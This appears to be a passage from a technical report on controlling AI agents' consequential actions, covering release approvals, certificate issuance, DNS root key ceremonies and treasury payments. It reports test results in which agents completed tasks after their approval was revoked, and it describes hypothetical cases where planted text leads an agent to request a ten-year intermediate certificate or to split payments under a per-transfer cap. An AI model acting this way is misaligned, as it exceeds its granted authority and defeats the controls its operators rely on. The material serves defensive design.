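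After the service refused, the agents published to staging in eleven of the twelve runs and stopped in the other. They had separate approval for staging, and their instructions told them to use it if they lost approval for production. The result suggests that a refusal does not have to waste an agent's work. The runs did not test what the agents would do with no permitted alternative, when a determined agent might look for another credential. The two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, published in only 2 of their 32 runs and usually ran out of steps first, so their runs add little evidence.

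Telling an agent about a revocation helps, but not enough to replace the check. In a separate set of office-type tasks, an owner withdrew an approval or changed another necessary fact partway through. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without valid authority, and Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a prompt notice, those figures fell to one and zero. When the models received no notice but could look up the status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually looked it up and completed only two tasks without valid authority, while Sonnet 5.5 still completed 22. An owner can also revoke an approval after the agent last looks up its status, and even a careful agent would not know.

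In another test, all five models sent two writes in one batch, both approved for version 7 of a record. The first write created version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. The unprotected software applied the second write in all five cases, while the protected software refused it in all five. If an agent releases several changes together, two releases approved against the same live system could conflict in the same way.

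The check adds almost no time. In tests with separate approval and resource services, the complete path took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro's software added less than one millisecond on average over a simpler program that made the same decision. The tests used small database writes, not deployments, but even the whole path would be negligible in a release that takes minutes. Competition for one target matters more. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and 15 had to start again because the record's version had changed. For production releases that is mostly desirable, since the other 15 approvals were based on the system's state before the change.

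Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked proofs assume that the policy lists every fact that matters, and they cannot protect against a bad approval. If a manager approves a harmful release and never reconsiders, the grant is still valid.

### The case against approval boards

Many companies send releases for approval to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, argues that this does more harm than good. Its 2019 research found that approval by an outside board or senior manager was associated with worse delivery performance, and found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation, which its data supported, is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier and harder to diagnose.

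Earlier surveys had similar results. *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Kim and Humble, used data from 2014 to 2017 and found that outside approval correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Octopus Deploy, which quotes the book in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, sells deployment software and has an interest in the conclusion, but the finding comes from the book.

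*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, uses company records rather than surveys to analyse over a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The boards that reviewed major changes approved more than 90% of them, and some boards rejected nothing all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better.

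These figures are weaker evidence against approval boards than they appear. Firms send their hardest changes to the board, so those changes would probably fail more often even if the board helped. A high approval rate could mean that the board rubber-stamps changes, or that teams prepare carefully because they expect questions. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer failures, which weakens a general case against oversight. DORA's results are also correlations, and badly run companies may create boards because their releases keep failing.

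The best reply to DORA is that its evidence mainly concerns routine releases that a team can reverse. A failure rate counts a broken button and a ruined database as one failure each. A firm that makes 35,000 changes a year, the average in the FCA's sample, would have 560 failures at a failure rate of 1.6%. If a board prevented one disaster on the scale of Knight's, the rate would fall from 1.600% to 1.597%. No survey would detect that difference, even though preventing the disaster might save the company. In the FCA's data, changes also caused 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity, compared with 7.4% of customer-facing incidents overall.

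This reply shows only that the evidence doesn't rule out boards being useful in rare, severe cases. A committee reading a summary would probably have missed both the eighth server and the twenty-first item. The two cases favour a reviewer close enough to the work to inspect the specific risk, and DORA recommends much the same. It keeps peer review by someone other than the author, adds automated testing, and calls for extra scrutiny of high-risk changes. It also lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake.

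Coding agents make the choice more urgent because they increase the number of changes. Google Cloud (2025), summarizing DORA's 2025 report, says that AI adoption is still associated with less stable software delivery, and that more changes cause instability where testing and feedback are weak. A board that already approves nine in ten major changes is unlikely to review them more carefully if their number triples.

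### What can run without a person

An agent can reasonably deploy without human approval when the release reaches a small group first and the previous version still works with data the new one writes. Monitoring must be able to detect likely faults during the waiting period, and the release service must be able to restore the old version remotely on every affected machine. The release should not cause anything irreversible in the meantime, such as a payment or a mass email. Most changes to a website's layout or an internal reporting tool meet these conditions. Signed test results, fixed rules and a commit-time check are enough for these changes, and a compulsory approval would mostly train people to approve without checking.

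He and Yu propose sorting changes by a numerical score. Their software adds up five weighted quantities: how much the change affects, how much new privilege it requires, how sensitive the data is, how hard the change is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is. Higher scores lead to stricter checks or outright refusal. Using a sum is a weakness because a small, well-understood but irreversible deletion can score lower than a large change that is easy to undo. They also allow the policy to require stricter checks for whole classes of action regardless of score, and destructive changes should be one of those classes.

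A data migration, which changes how a system stores its records, can often be split so that only part of it needs approval. In the shop example, an agent could add the combined name field, copy the names into it and switch the software over without deleting the old fields. If something goes wrong, the old version still works. The deletion comes weeks later as a separate release, with a person's approval, a backup that someone has test-restored, and a hold period. Combining the two steps saves little and makes the release irreversible, which risks the kind of loss PocketOS suffered when an agent deleted its database.

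Publishing a package to the public should also require approval, because within minutes other people have copies that the publisher can't recall. So should any release that sends money or messages in bulk as soon as it starts.

Emergency changes are harder to classify. The FCA found that 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly below the rate for other changes, though an incident already open may have hidden some of the failures. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast enough to use in an emergency. An agent could have standing permission to roll back to a version that recently ran well with the current data and settings, but it should not be allowed to improvise repairs in a live system, as Knight's engineers did.

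Changes to the pipeline itself need the strictest control, however small they look. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, someone could lower the required test coverage from 80% to zero by editing one number. Adding one public key to the hub's list would let the holder of the matching secret key sign passing test results for any release. An agent that can make either change alone can rewrite the other controls instead of having to defeat them. The same is true if it can edit the list of reviewers, the thresholds that trigger automatic rollback, or the tests that protect the most important functions. These files should be kept where agents can propose changes but cannot merge them, and two people should approve each change. SLSA similarly recommends that erasing content from a repository's history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

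## Certificate issuance

A certificate is a file, signed by a certificate authority, that links a public key to a name such as a website's address. Browsers rely on certificates to tell a bank's computers from an impostor's, for example. An agent that looks after servers may need dozens of certificates a day, and nearly all of those requests should be granted without human approval. A few requests are for certificates that would let the holder impersonate other services for years, and these can differ from the harmless requests in only two or three fields.

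### The chain from root to website

A website sends its certificate to each visitor's browser and proves that it has the matching secret key. The browser checks the name and the dates, then the signature. Usually an intermediate authority has signed the site's certificate (the end certificate), and a root authority has signed the intermediate's. Makers of browsers and operating systems ship a list of the roots they trust. If the signatures lead from the site to a root on that list, the browser accepts the site without asking anyone.

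An intermediate certificate authority (CA) does the daily signing so that the root CA's key can stay offline in a vault. If someone misuses the intermediate's key, the root CA can revoke the intermediate and certify a new one, and browsers don't have to change their lists of trusted roots.

The most common kind of certificate shows only that the requester controlled a web address when the certificate authority checked, so a fraudster who registers a lookalike of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it. Phone apps, payment terminals and servers that call each other also rely on certificates, and most cannot refer a doubtful one to a person.

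Any trusted certificate authority can certify any domain name unless its own certificate limits which names it can certify. The security of a bank's site therefore depends on every authority that browsers trust, including ones the bank has never dealt with.

### Why a wrong certificate keeps working

Once an authority has signed a certificate, the holder can present it to any browser that trusts the root until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it. Authorities and browser makers agree the rules for revocation in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) give an authority 24 hours to revoke after the most serious faults, such as a stolen key, and five days after most others.

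Revoking a certificate changes only the authority's records, so each program that relies on the certificate has to check its status separately. Authorities publish lists of revoked certificates, and some also answer queries about single certificates. Browsers that send these queries have usually loaded the page even when no answer came, because otherwise a fault at the authority would block all its customers' sites. An attacker who controls the victim's network can therefore defeat the check by blocking the query. Chrome and Firefox now download condensed revocation data in advance, but Chrome's data covers only a selection of certificates. Many command-line tools and server programs don't check for revocation unless configured to.

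### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers worldwide trusted and that also supplied certificates to the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated its collapse for the government. The firm's final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and obtained the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and called the list incomplete.

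DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion. It had missed a certificate covering all addresses that end in google.com, which someone posted publicly on 28 August. By then attackers had been using it for weeks to pose as Google. Browsers had sent status queries about it from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. That is a rough count of the victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers sent no queries. Revoking the certificate could not restore the privacy of messages or passwords that the attackers had already read.

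The secret keys were in an HSM, and the intruder misused them without needing to extract them, much as Adobe's attackers did a year later. DigiNotar's staff activated each key with a smartcard but kept no records of when they did so. Logs on some servers showed that the software had signed revocation lists automatically, which it could do only with an active key. The intruder also controlled the server that issued certificates for retail payments, but the smartcard for that server had reportedly stayed in a vault. If so, nobody could have used that server's key to issue a false certificate.

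The intruder had altered records on the compromised servers, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not rule out further false certificates, some possibly with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. All certificates from the affected certificate authorities became untrustworthy, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September 2011, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not promptly reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

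### Automatic issuance and shorter lifetimes

Since DigiNotar, the industry has moved away from having a person review every certificate, for good reasons. Most website certificates now come through ACME, a protocol that lets a server request and renew certificates without human help. The server asks for a certificate for its domain, and the authority replies with a random value. The server publishes the value at that domain or in the domain's records in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. If the authority finds the value there, it signs the certificate. The exchange usually takes seconds.

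Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority built around ACME, issues millions of certificates a day. At one minute each, reviewing just one million would take about 2,000 people a full working day. Reviewers would also add little, because the authority needs to know whether the requester controls the address, and a program can check that better by fetching a random value from the address than a person can by reading a form. If a late approval let a certificate expire, browsers would warn visitors away from the site.

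Shorter certificate lifetimes make manual approval even less practical. A CA/Browser Forum (2025) ballot schedules a cut in the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. It also reduces how long a certificate authority may reuse an earlier check of domain control.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of a domain check | Minimum renewals a year for 1,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
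| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | about 920 |
| 15 March 2026 (now in force) | 200 days | 200 days | about 1,830 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 3,650 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | about 7,770 |

DigiCert, a large commercial certificate authority, already issues certificates for at most 199 days, one day under the limit, and will reduce this to 99 days on 1 March 2027. Longer certificates issued before the 200-day limit took effect still work, according to Stanford University IT, so a few 398-day certificates will last until April 2027.

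By 2029, a company with 1,000 certificates would have to approve about 30 renewals every working day, nearly all identical to the previous ones, and by the second month few reviewers would still read them carefully.

A short lifetime limits the harm from an unrevoked certificate but does little against a fast attack. If the Google certificate had followed the 2029 rule, it would have expired on 26 August 2011, two days before it was discovered but after most of the damage. The intruder could also have issued a replacement while the key remained available. Much shorter lifetimes help more. The Forum's rules already let authorities omit revocation information from certificates that last seven days or less, since these expire before many programs would learn of a revocation.

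### What checks a request when no person does

Domain validation, the check in which the authority looks for its random value, is the main control. Since March 2025 authorities have had to repeat it from several points on the internet, which makes it harder for an attacker to fool them by diverting traffic near one of those points. Domain validation stops strangers but does little about a misled agent, because an agent that runs the company's web server controls the address. The most useful precaution is to limit which addresses the agent can validate. An agent that can edit the company's DNS records can validate every address in the domain, not just the address of a server where it can publish files.

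The domain's owner can also publish a CAA record, a DNS entry that lists the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Authorities have had to check for one since September 2017. Some support a stricter form that names a customer account, so a request from any other account fails even if the agent passes validation. The agent should not be able to edit this record either.

Name constraints apply one level higher, to intermediate authorities. A root authority can state in an intermediate's certificate that the intermediate may certify only names under a given domain, such as example.com. Programs that enforce the constraint will reject certificates the intermediate signs for any other name. A company that runs its own intermediate can usually use name constraints because it knows which names it owns, but authorities that serve the general public rarely can because their customers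 may have any name.

Transparency logs help detect certificates that should not have been issued. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits its contents to public logs from which entries cannot be removed. The logs return signed receipts, and the main browsers reject public certificates that lack them. Google's engineers developed the system after the DigiNotar breach. At the time, the owner of a domain name had no reliable way to find out who else had a certificate for it. A company can now compare the logs with its own inventory every hour and investigate any certificate it does not recognise. The logs help only if someone monitors them, and an unauthorised certificate will already exist by the time it is noticed.

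Logging can also expose confidential names, which an agent could easily overlook. If it requests a public certificate for an address containing the name of an unannounced product, that name becomes public within about a day, and no one can remove it from the logs. A company should therefore use an internal certificate authority for names it wants to keep private.

### Requests that need more than automatic checks

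A new intermediate authority needs the most caution, because its holder can issue certificates without asking anyone. The automatic checks described so far all run when an authority handles a request, and a holder who misused the intermediate would skip them.

A code-signing certificate lets its holder sign software that other people's computers will trust. Expiry gives less protection here than it does for websites. Windows, for example, usually still accepts a signature after the certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows it was made before then. The CA/Browser Forum's code-signing rules require the owner to keep the secret key in a hardware module. The module prevents copying of the key but, as Sambrook and Sovio's trials showed, does not prevent a misled agent from signing the wrong file. A person should approve the certificate, and each release signed with it needs a separate check.

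A wildcard certificate covers every address one level below a domain, such as shop.example.com and login.example.com. Companies like wildcards because one certificate replaces many, but its secret key then tends to end up on many machines. An attacker who steals the key from a neglected test server can pose as the login page. A wildcard for a small branch used only for testing can be issued automatically, but a person should approve one that covers a company's main domain. The reviewer should ask why separate certificates would not do, since they cost almost nothing with ACME.

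Some internal certificates grant access instead of just identifying a machine. In Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many computers, a certificate that places its holder in the group system:masters gives complete control, and Kubernetes cannot revoke such a certificate individually. The CA/Browser Forum rules do not apply to a company's internal certificate authority, and its certificates do not normally appear in public logs, so no outsider would notice one that was wrongly issued. An agent that can request an administrator certificate for itself can bypass every limit on its ordinary account. Such a request warrants approval from someone other than the person who set the agent's task, and the certificate should expire within hours.

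### Multi-person control at certificate authorities

Public certificate authorities (CAs) already separate routine requests from dangerous ones. An intermediate CA can sign end certificates automatically, but the Baseline Requirements allow a root CA to sign only after an authorised person deliberately gives a direct command. No sequence of automated requests should therefore be able to produce a new intermediate CA.

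The rule for operating a root requires only one person, but backing up, storing or recovering its secret key requires at least two people in trusted roles, acting together in a secured place. To create a root key, the authority must follow a written script and either have an independent auditor watch the whole process or film it. Many authorities go further and set up the root's HSM so that several cardholders must be present to activate it.

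Requiring cardholders to activate a signing key is weak protection if it is the only control, however many cardholders it takes. Once DigiNotar's keys were active, its smartcards gave no further protection, because anyone who controlled the server could sign whatever they liked. To protect individual signatures, the cardholders have to see what they are signing and deactivate the key afterwards, as the operators of the DNS root key do.

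### The DNS root key ceremony

Domain validation depends on authentic answers from the DNS. Many domains sign their answers using a system called DNSSEC, and in 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to require certificate authorities to verify those signatures where they exist. Like certificates, the signatures form a chain, which ends in a single key for the whole internet, the root key signing key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps this key through its IANA function. Verisign, an American company, has a second key that signs the root's everyday records. ICANN's key signs only the list of keys currently in use, so four signing sessions a year are normally enough.

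CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), by Verisign's Duane Wessels, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describe the sessions, known as ceremonies:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file listing the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter.
2. At one of two secure sites, an administrator and a witness enter the safe room together. Two other staff members each know the combination of one safe. One safe contains the HSMs and a laptop, and the other contains locked boxes with the smartcards that activate an HSM.
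3. Volunteers from the internet's technical community, called crypto officers, open the boxes. Each box needs the officer's own key and a second key that the administrator holds.
4. The administrator starts the laptop from a disc that nobody can write to and connects an HSM. Three officers' cards go into the HSM, one at a time.
5. The laptop reads Verisign's file, checks it, and displays the keys, their dates and the file's hash as a list of ordinary words.
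6. A Verisign representative, whose identity the participants have checked, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy. Everyone compares them with the screen.
7. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign. The staff save the signatures, switch off the HSM and lock the equipment away.

Three of seven officers must take part to use the DNS root zone's key-signing key (KSK). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign. Their cards unlock a complete key inside a hardware security module, so the hardware enforces multi-party approval, but this is not threshold custody. The policy does split the key that protects the backups into seven shares, five of which are needed to recover it.

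Comparing the hashes aloud is a form of action binding, because it confirms that the file on the laptop is the one Verisign sent. But this doesn't confirm that Verisign put the right keys in the file, and the officers have no independent way to check. The laptop helps by checking that the request follows from the previous one, though a compromise inside Verisign might still go undetected. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, which limits the consequences.

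The quorum of officers seems to protect the key mainly by making misuse easy to notice. The published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every officer's card. If too few officers can travel, IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* provides for drilling open their boxes, with cameras running and witnesses signing statements. Staff with access to the building could therefore, in principle, act without the officers, but they would have a hard time doing so secretly, given the cameras, the sealed bags and the safes that no one person can open.

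IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists about a dozen people as the minimum attendance for a ceremony, and the organisers try to bring a fourth officer in case one of the three cannot take part. This much staffing is reasonable for a key that much of the internet depends on and that signs on a known timetable, but it would make no sense for website certificates.

### The 2026 change of root key

In 2026 ICANN replaced the root key for only the second time. Its staff generated the new key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. This left 21 months for software around the world to add it as a trusted key before it began signing on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems.

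ICANN can return to the old key until 11 January 2027, when it plans to revoke that key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, from August 2026, includes separate signing logs for going ahead with the new key, extending the existing phase and backing out. If the change had gone badly, the operators would have had signatures ready and would not have needed to fly three officers to a vault during an outage. ICANN plans to delete the old key in April 2027, according to the calendar in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

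Other organisations can copy this part of the process more easily than they can copy the safes. Approvers can authorise the rollback at the same meeting as the change, while they have time to read both.

### A one-day certificate and a ten-year one

Suppose a company runs an internal certificate authority and lets an agent request certificates from it. The agent requests a 24-hour certificate for the reporting service. Software checks that the service is on the agent's list, that the lifetime is within the limit, and that the certificate cannot sign others. The software then issues the certificate in about a second and records it. If planted text caused the request and an attacker has the matching private key, the attacker can pose as the reporting service for up to 24 hours. That could be serious if the service handles salary data, but it affects only one service and ends when the certificate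 expires.

A week later, someone tells the agent to stop renewals from failing overnight. The agent reasons that a longer-lived certificate would fail less often, and that one able to issue other certificates would solve the problem for every service. It requests a certificate that is valid for ten years and can issue others. The new request differs from the first mainly in its expiry date and the yes-or-no field that grants this permission. An HSM that signs whatever the software forwards would sign both.

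Whoever holds the key for the second certificate, an intermediate, can issue certificates for the login server, the payment system or an administrator, and every machine that trusts the company's root will accept them. The company's list of permitted names, 24-hour limit and issuance log won't apply to these certificates, because the holder can issue them without contacting the company's authority. If the company discovers the mistake a year later, it can revoke the intermediate, but it must also find and reconfigure every program that ignores revocation. It might have to replace its root everywhere.

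The software should refuse the second request, and the agent's credential should not give it access to any key that can sign an intermediate. If the company needs a new intermediate, the agent can draft the request. Two people from different teams should then decide which names it may certify, how long it lasts and whether it may create further intermediates. Each should compare the request's hash on their own device before they activate the root's HSM together, and lock their card away afterwards. A day's delay hardly matters, since companies plan new intermediates weeks ahead. The reviewers would probably find that the agent had asked for the wrong thing, and that fixing the renewal program would be enough. Renewing the one-day certificate for ten years would take about 3,650 requests, and the company could refuse any of them.

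## Treasury transfer

A company can revoke a bad certificate, but if an agent pays the wrong account, the chance of recovering the money depends on the payment system and on how soon someone notices. A cardholder may have months to dispute a purchase, while nobody can recall a confirmed blockchain transfer. Most of the controls that finance departments already use for this problem also suit agents. The easiest mistake in applying them is to limit each payment but not the total.

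### When a payment becomes final

A payment is final when neither the payer nor the payer's bank can cancel it. After that, the money normally comes back only if the recipient returns it or a court intervenes.

| Payment | When the recipient has the money | How the payer can get it back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Usually within a few days | The card's issuer reclaims it through a chargeback | Usually up to 120 days |
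| Instant transfer in euros | Within 10 seconds | The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank | Up to 13 months to ask after a fraud, with no right to the money |
| Large-value system | At settlement, often within seconds | The payer asks the recipient | Cancellation only while the order is waiting |
| Blockchain transfer | About 13 minutes on Ethereum, about an hour on Bitcoin | The payer asks the recipient | No recall after confirmation |

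In a chargeback, the bank that issued the card takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and the merchant has to show that the charge was valid. The card networks allow this only on listed grounds, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and these don't include an agent's poor choice of product. Many suppliers also refuse cards for large invoices because of the fees.

After an instant transfer, the recipient's bank usually needs its customer's consent to return the money, and a thief will have moved it by then. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer approves a transfer. Payers may approve a transfer despite a mismatch, and companies that submit payments in bulk may opt out of the check. A company that lets an agent pay suppliers should keep the check and have its software reject any transfer with a mismatch.

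Large-value payment systems, such as Fedwire in the US and T2 in the euro area, settle each payment separately between banks' accounts at the central bank. Settlement is final by design, so a bank that receives $50 million can pass it on immediately without worrying that someone will reverse the payment.

A blockchain transfer becomes harder to reverse with each new block of transactions, and no bank can step in to undo it. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 through such transfers. Companies often keep large balances in threshold custody because they can't count on recovering a bad transfer. The issuers of some tokens, including the dollar-backed USDC, can freeze an address, but that helps only if someone alerts them before the thief exchanges the tokens.

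A payer's bank often has to refund payments that the payer did not authorise, but a company whose own agent sent the payment with valid credentials may struggle to argue that it was unauthorised.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On 4 February 2016, hackers with access to the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank held some of its dollars. The orders went over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct each other, and passed its authentication checks. Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide* reports that a US indictment put the total at about $951 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes the theft to a North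 Korean hacking team.

The New York Fed paid five of the orders. Four sent a total of $81 million to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines, and one sent $20 million to Sri Lanka. The Fed held the other 30, worth about $850 million, reportedly because the word "Jupiter" triggered a human review. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and a shipping company under US sanctions was also named Jupiter.

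Luck also helped stop the $20 million Sri Lankan payment. The thieves had misspelled "foundation" in the payee's name, which prompted a query and, according to Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh Sues Philippine Bank Over $81 Million Cyber Heist*, cost them millions. PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*, which draws on the US criminal complaint, credits the recipient's bank with stopping the transfer. The money went back to Bangladesh Bank's account.

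The thieves had several days to move the money sent to the Philippines. According to the complaint, malware interfered with the confirmations and message records that staff would normally have used to spot the orders. The thieves also timed the orders to take advantage of bank closures. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, the New York Fed was closed on Saturday and Sunday, and Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines. Most of the money left the RCBC accounts on Tuesday, five days after the orders.

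Bangladesh Bank had recovered only $15 million of the $81 million when it sued RCBC in New York in 2019, according to The Express Tribune. RCBC called the suit baseless. A Dhaka court has since ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). The American litigation was still going in April 2026, ten years after the theft, as shown by a New York Supreme Court decision in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026).

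### Preparing, releasing and checking

A finance department normally has one employee prepare a payment and another release it, and the bank's software stops one login from doing both. An agent suits the preparer's job because it can read an invoice, match it to the purchase order, check whether the invoice has already been paid and fill in the payment details. It should have no access to the releaser's login. A second agent is a poor substitute for the releaser, because two agents that read the same doctored invoice will probably make the same mistake. The releaser should check the payee and the amount in the bank's own app, since an agent's summary could leave out whatever is wrong.

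An approved payee list restricts payments to accounts that someone has already checked. Fraudsters get around it by posing as a real supplier and announcing new bank details. The list therefore has to tie each name to an account number, and software should treat changed details as a new payee. Adding a payee can do more damage than any single payment because it allows many payments. An agent may propose a new payee, but a person should add it.

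Many companies require a call-back check when a supplier's payment details are new or changed. Someone phones the supplier on a number from the contract or from earlier dealings and asks whether the details are right. The number in the email that announced the change may belong to a fraudster, and an agent that searches its inbox for the supplier's number could easily pick that one.

A hold period works well for the first payment to a new account, since few suppliers will mind an extra day. The hold should include at least one working day. In the Bangladesh case, a 24-hour hold that started on a Thursday would have expired on Friday, when the central bank's offices were closed.

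Requiring different people to prepare and release payments would probably not have prevented the Bangladesh Bank theft, because the thieves had stolen credentials and controlled the machines that sent the orders. A list of approved payees held at the New York Fed, outside the thieves' reach, would have helped much more, because the orders named private payees that a central bank had little reason to pay. A daily limit might have helped less than the list, because a central bank's ordinary payments are large.

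### Dynamic linking

When a payer approves a payment online, European payment rules require a form of action binding called dynamic linking. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's approval, for example with a fingerprint in the bank's app, produces an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The bank checks the code against the payment before making it. If either detail has changed, the code fails and the payer has to approve again.

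Suppose an agent prepares a payment of €7,500 to a supplier and the treasurer approves it. If malware later swaps in another account number, the authentication code will no longer be valid. But if the agent took the wrong account number from a forged invoice, the treasurer will approve that number and the code will match it.

The rules are looser for batch payments, which companies use to pay many of their suppliers. The code for a batch must cover the total amount and the list of payees, but not the amount for each payee. If a batch contains €40,000 for one supplier and €10,000 for another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing anything the code must cover. A company can close this gap by having its approver sign a hash of the whole payment file.

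Several exemptions from this approval matter for agents. A bank may skip it for payees on the payer's own trusted list, but the payer must authenticate to add a name to that list. It may also skip approval for online payments of up to €30, but only until the payments since the last approval total €100 or number five, depending on which limit the bank uses. Companies can have a wider exemption if they pay through dedicated corporate systems that regulators accept as equally secure. Much automated treasury work may fall under this exemption, so a company can't assume that its bank will ask a person to approve each payment.

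### Limits on each payment and on the total

Suppose a company lets an agent send up to $10,000 per transfer and sets no other limit. An attacker plants text that gets the agent to make forty transfers of $9,900. Each transfer is within the limit, but together they move $396,000.

The table shows what happens to the same forty requests, all made within a few hours, under different rules. The $10,000 cap per transfer applies under every rule.

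| Additional limit | Transfers that go through | Money moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $396,000 |
| $50,000 a day for each payee, with the requests split evenly among four payees | 20 | $198,000 |
| $50,000 a day in total, resetting at midnight, with half the requests on each side of midnight | 10 | $99,000 |
| $50,000 in total over any 24 hours | 5 | $49,500 |

Documentation from Dakota, a payments company, explains that if an agent has a separate budget for each payee but no overall ceiling, each new payee increases the total the agent can spend, although nobody has approved a larger amount. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a customer can add a payee to an agent's rule. Replacing one payee with another also counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

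The running total must also include every transfer, whichever route it takes. If three agents share an account and each has its own counter, the real limit is three times the stated one. Simultaneous requests can also break the limit. If $45,000 of a $50,000 limit has already gone out and the software checks two requests against that figure, it can approve another $5,000 for each. To prevent this, the software has to check and update the total in one indivisible step, as with the approval check before a software release.

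A company can set the daily ceiling on transfers according to how much it could lose before anyone notices. With a ceiling of $50,000 and a weekly review of the bank statement, it could lose about $350,000. Reviewing the statement daily would cut that to about $50,000 and would probably cause less trouble than lowering the ceiling.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) extends bound approval to purchases an agent makes while the user is away. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, and released version 0.2. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement to 28 April. The FIDO Alliance is now using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard as the starting point for its own specifications.

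AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can use the approval of one purchase to pay for another.

If the user is present, they see the final purchase on a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, and sign both mandates. If the user will be away, the process has more steps:

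1. The agent drafts conditions for the purchase, and the user approves them on the same kind of screen. The result is a pair of open mandates, which name the agent's public key so that no other program can use them.
2. The agent finds a suitable purchase, and the merchant signs the checkout.
3. The agent signs a pair of closed mandates, with the exact goods, amount and payee.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and compares the closed payment mandate with the user's conditions. If everything fits, it releases a payment token that works only for this purchase.
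5. The merchant checks the goods against the user's conditions and starts the payment. Signed receipts go back to the agent and the payment companies.

In the documentation's example, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of sneakers from one merchant within one hour for at most $200, and the agent buys them for $199.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. That seems right for agents that handle money. A misled agent can still pick a bad product, but it can't pay an unlisted merchant or exceed the price limit if the other parties do their checks.

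AP2's *Payment Mandate* has separate conditions for the size of each payment and for the total. A user can set a price range, a list of payees, a schedule for repeat payments and a budget for all payments under one open mandate. Setting only the price range on a reusable mandate repeats the forty-transfer mistake, because it limits each payment but not the total. Each budget covers only one mandate, so four mandates with $1,000 budgets allow $4,000.

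Overlapping purchases could exceed the total. The agent's software must not use an open mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If the conditions allow two cards from different providers, each provider might see only the spending on its own card. The user then depends on ordinary code in the agent's application to prevent the overlap.

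The specification's units are also unclear. It defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. It names a currency for the budget but does not specify whether the amount is in dollars or cents. Two companies that read the same budget differently would disagree by a factor of 100.

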